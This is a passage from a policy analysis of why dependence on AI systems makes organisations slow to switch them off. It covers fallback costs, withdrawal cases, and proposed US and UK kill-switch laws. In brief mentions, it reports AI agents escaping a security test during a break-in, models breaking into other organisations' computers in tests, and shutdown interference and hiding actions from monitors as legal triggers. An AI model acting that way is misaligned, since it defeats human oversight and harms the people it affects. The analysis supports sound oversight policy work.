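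The answer also depends on whether the organization counts harm to other people. If two-thirds of the $100 million in harm would fall on others and the firm with the weak fallback ignores that share, it will not switch the system off until the probability reaches 45%. A regulator that makes the firm pay for harm to others would bring this threshold back to 15%.

A short pause may be better than either stopping for 20 days or carrying on. Suppose the firm with the weak fallback can switch the system off and find out within two days whether the fault is real. The two days cost $2.4 million, including switching. There is then a 10% chance that the system has to stay off for the other 18 days, which would cost another $12.6 million. On average the firm loses about $3.7 million, compared with $10 million if it carries on. So even a heavily dependent organization can often afford to switch a system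 off while it checks for a fault, as long as the check is quick.

### Testing the argument on the cases

If the argument is right, organizations will tend to be slower to stop systems they depend on heavily, and more likely to reverse a decision to stop them. The levels of dependence in this table are rough judgments based on the facts of each case.

| Case | Dependence | Substitute | Who decided | Time to stop | Did the decision hold? |
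|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Low | Previous version | OpenAI | About a day | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | High for some users | GPT-5 | OpenAI | No notice | No, reversed within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Lower than in August | Newer models | OpenAI | 15 days | Yes |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Low | Opus 4.8 | US government | Under five hours | For 19 days |
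| Claude at the health department | Moderate | ChatGPT and Gemini | US president | Hours | A court blocked the order after 27 days |
| Claude at the Pentagon | High | None on classified networks at first | President and defense secretary | About seven months | Yes |
| OpenAI's research prototype | Low | Other OpenAI models | OpenAI | Ten days | Yes, as of late August 2026 |
| Philips ventilators | Vital for some patients | Scarce | Philips | Repairs unfinished after almost five years | Yes, but patients could keep using them |

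The table partly supports the argument. The Pentagon and the ventilator patients were the most dependent on what they were using and had the fewest substitutes, and they took the longest. But the Pentagon had six months to finish, so dependence does not explain all of the delay. High dependence delayed the removal but did not prevent the Pentagon from completing it, during a year in which it was using Claude in military operations.

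OpenAI took ten days to switch off the prototype because its staff had trouble finding every version of it. Dependence had little to do with the delay, since the versions would have been just as hard to find if nobody had wanted to use them.

Users' objections brought a system back in only one case, that of GPT-4o in August 2025. This resembles what the argument predicts, but OpenAI had removed the model to simplify its product, so it gave up very little by restoring it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in 2026, apparently for safety reasons, it did not restore the model despite the petitions.

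The disruption from removing an AI system also matters less to people who won't have to work without it. The officials who ordered the removal of Fable 5, and of Claude at the health department, did not have to do their own work without those systems, so dependence could hardly deter them.

The table's biggest weakness is that it includes only cases where somebody decided to stop. If a manager found a fault but left the system on because of the backlog, there would probably be no public record. The closest documented case is OpenAI's decision to keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face break-in. The cost of withdrawing a major product may have influenced that decision. But OpenAI also had evidence that the version its customers used was much safer, so it might have made the same choice even if withdrawal had cost nothing.

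Regulators could collect better evidence by asking banks to report each time they considered turning off an important AI system, including the times they decided against it. If banks with weak fallbacks were more likely than other banks to keep a system running despite equally serious faults, the argument that dependence makes AI systems harder to switch off would be much stronger.

### Rival suppliers and the lessons of earlier failures

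An organization can depend heavily on AI without depending on any one model. The health department's employees could still use ChatGPT and Gemini on the day they lost Claude, and most Fable 5 users could go back to Opus 4.8. Competition between suppliers therefore makes it easier for customers to drop a dangerous model, if they have already tested another.

Competition, however, makes it more expensive for a developer to pause its main model. A pause gives customers a reason to try a rival's model, and some may not come back. The easier it is for them to leave, the more revenue the developer risks. Arrangements that make customers more willing to stop using a model could therefore make its developer less willing to withdraw it.

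Disruption can also lead organizations to prepare. The Pentagon, for example, approved models from several companies, and Cloudflare rehearsed emergency access to its tools. In these cases, dependence led to a failure or the fear of one, and the organization then made the next failure easier to manage. If organizations do this often enough, switching off an AI system need not keep getting more disruptive.

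People tend to prepare for the kind of failure they have just had. An insurer that loses Claude for three hours will probably arrange access to another model, which is sensible, but it learns little about whether its claims handlers could work for three weeks without any model. An insurer whose supplier never fails gets no warning, so its fallback arrangements may deteriorate the most.

### A fault that all the substitutes share

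Rival suppliers and experience of short outages don't help much if all the available models have the same fault. Suppose a firm can keep 80% of the system's value by switching to a rival's model, but only 30% by using people and older software. If engineers estimate a 10% chance of serious harm from one model, the firm should switch to a rival's, because switching is worthwhile above a 5% chance. If they estimate the same 10% chance for every model the firm could use, it should carry on, because falling back on people and older software is worthwhile only above 15%. This firm would look well prepared in a test that removed only one supplier.

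Nobody knows how likely such a fault is. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers during tests in 2026, so two developers can produce models with similar faults. But an unreleased Anthropic model stopped when it had evidence that its target was real, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued. Since models from the same company can differ this much, some of the alternatives may well not share a fault.

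Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the number of safeguards is less informative than what each one depends on. They add that spare copies can make matters worse, because a dangerous system is harder to stop when there are more copies of it. A fallback must not share the system's fault, so it could be an older model from before the fault appeared, ordinary software, or people.

An individual firm has little financial reason to pay for such a fallback. Suppose that keeping extra experienced staff would raise the share of value the firm can keep without AI from 30% to 50%, saving it $4 million in a 20-day stop. If the firm expects one such stop every ten years, the extra staff are worth $400,000 a year to it, which would pay for only a few people. A manager who let them go could defend the decision on cost alone. The firm would then be slower to stop a dangerous system, and much of the resulting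 harm could fall on others.

A shared fault would also make many organizations look for the same help at once. One insurer could perhaps hire 20 temporary claims handlers for a month, but the country's insurers could not all do so at the same time, just as Philips patients could not all buy another brand in 2021.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

If every firm has a reason to wait before switching off an AI system, a government may have to decide for all of them. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed emergency powers for this in 2026, usually under the name "kill switch".

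Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American bill on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, as saying that no existing law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models.

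The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop a model from answering, or shut it down completely.

The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps once it determined that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. They also include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

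The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would count. The agents were taking a security test when they escaped from it. The June order against Fable 5 would be even harder to justify under the bill, because that model had not escaped anyone's control or caused damage on that scale.

The bill requires the department to consider a gradual response when it writes the detailed rules. This could include slowing a model down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After an order, the developer must tell users as soon as practicable how it might affect them. But the bill itself does not require anyone to have a backup ready.

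A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force during that time, so a mistaken order could last a week. Five working days without AI would leave the insurer's claims desk with 1,200 claims waiting, far above its limit of 720.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised concerns about business continuity. An opinion piece in CyberScoop opposed mandatory kill switches because AI agents are becoming part of banking, power and water systems. It argued that the bill would deliberately build a point of failure into technology that the economy depends on.

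This objection treats dependence as a reason not to require a switch. It has some merit, since an attacker might gain control of the switch or an official might misuse it. But a supplier can already cut off a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in one evening. The bill would mainly give the government the power to order a cutoff. A water company that cannot run without a rented model is already in trouble whenever the supplier has an outage, so it needs a fallback whether or not the bill passes.

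In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office called for Congress to pass the bill in 2026. Lieu said that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models. The bill therefore would not cover an open-weight model that became dangerous, but a firm running one on its own computers could keep it as a fallback during a shutdown.

The bill was still a proposal in late October, when Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that current plans concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) thought in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that even who decides was unclear, as were what a kill switch would turn off and when using it would be justified.

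### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

British members of Parliament tried to add shutdown powers to a wider cybersecurity bill. Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed letting a minister shut down an AI system or a whole data center in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk.

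Sobel's proposal would require data center operators to rehearse shutdowns regularly. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could order compensation. The proposal does not require anyone to keep dependent services running, though it counts large-scale disruption to essential services among the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. Shutting down a whole data center could cause such disruption, because it would also stop any unrelated services running there.

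The House of Commons had not considered Sobel's proposal by June 3. Lord Clement-Jones later sought similar powers in the House of Lords, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly reported the response that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or another country developed a similar one, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report. This is a good objection if the danger is an AI system attacking Britain from abroad, but it is much weaker if the danger is British organizations using a faulty system. If a model were giving hospitals wrong drug doses, stopping British hospitals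 from using it would protect their patients even if hospitals elsewhere kept using it.

The government's amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products, but only on national security grounds. The amendments do not mention AI, but they could apply to it. Such an order would be similar to the US government's removal of Claude from its own agencies, except that it could also cover private companies.

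These amendments contain more safeguards for continuity than the kill-switch proposals do. Ministers could issue an order only if they considered it necessary and proportionate, and they would normally consult the organization and its supplier first. They could also require steps to limit the effect on essential services. An order requiring the organization to do something, such as remove a supplier's software, would have to allow a reasonable time. This protection may not cover a simple ban on using the software, so a ban might take effect at once. Ministers could also skip the consultation if they thought it would harm national security, and an organization might then have no warning.

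On October 19 the government proposed another amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interpreted the amendment as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections might reveal a shared fault earlier, giving users more time to prepare.

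The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). This stage is one of the last before a British bill becomes law.

Officials with any of these powers would face the same decision as the firm, but on a larger scale. If 1,000 firms like the one in the illustration used the same model, shutting it down for 20 days would cost them $5 billion if their fallbacks kept 80% of the model's value, and $15 billion if they kept 30%. With the weaker fallbacks, officials would need to believe that the danger was three times as large, or three times as likely, before a shutdown was worth its cost.
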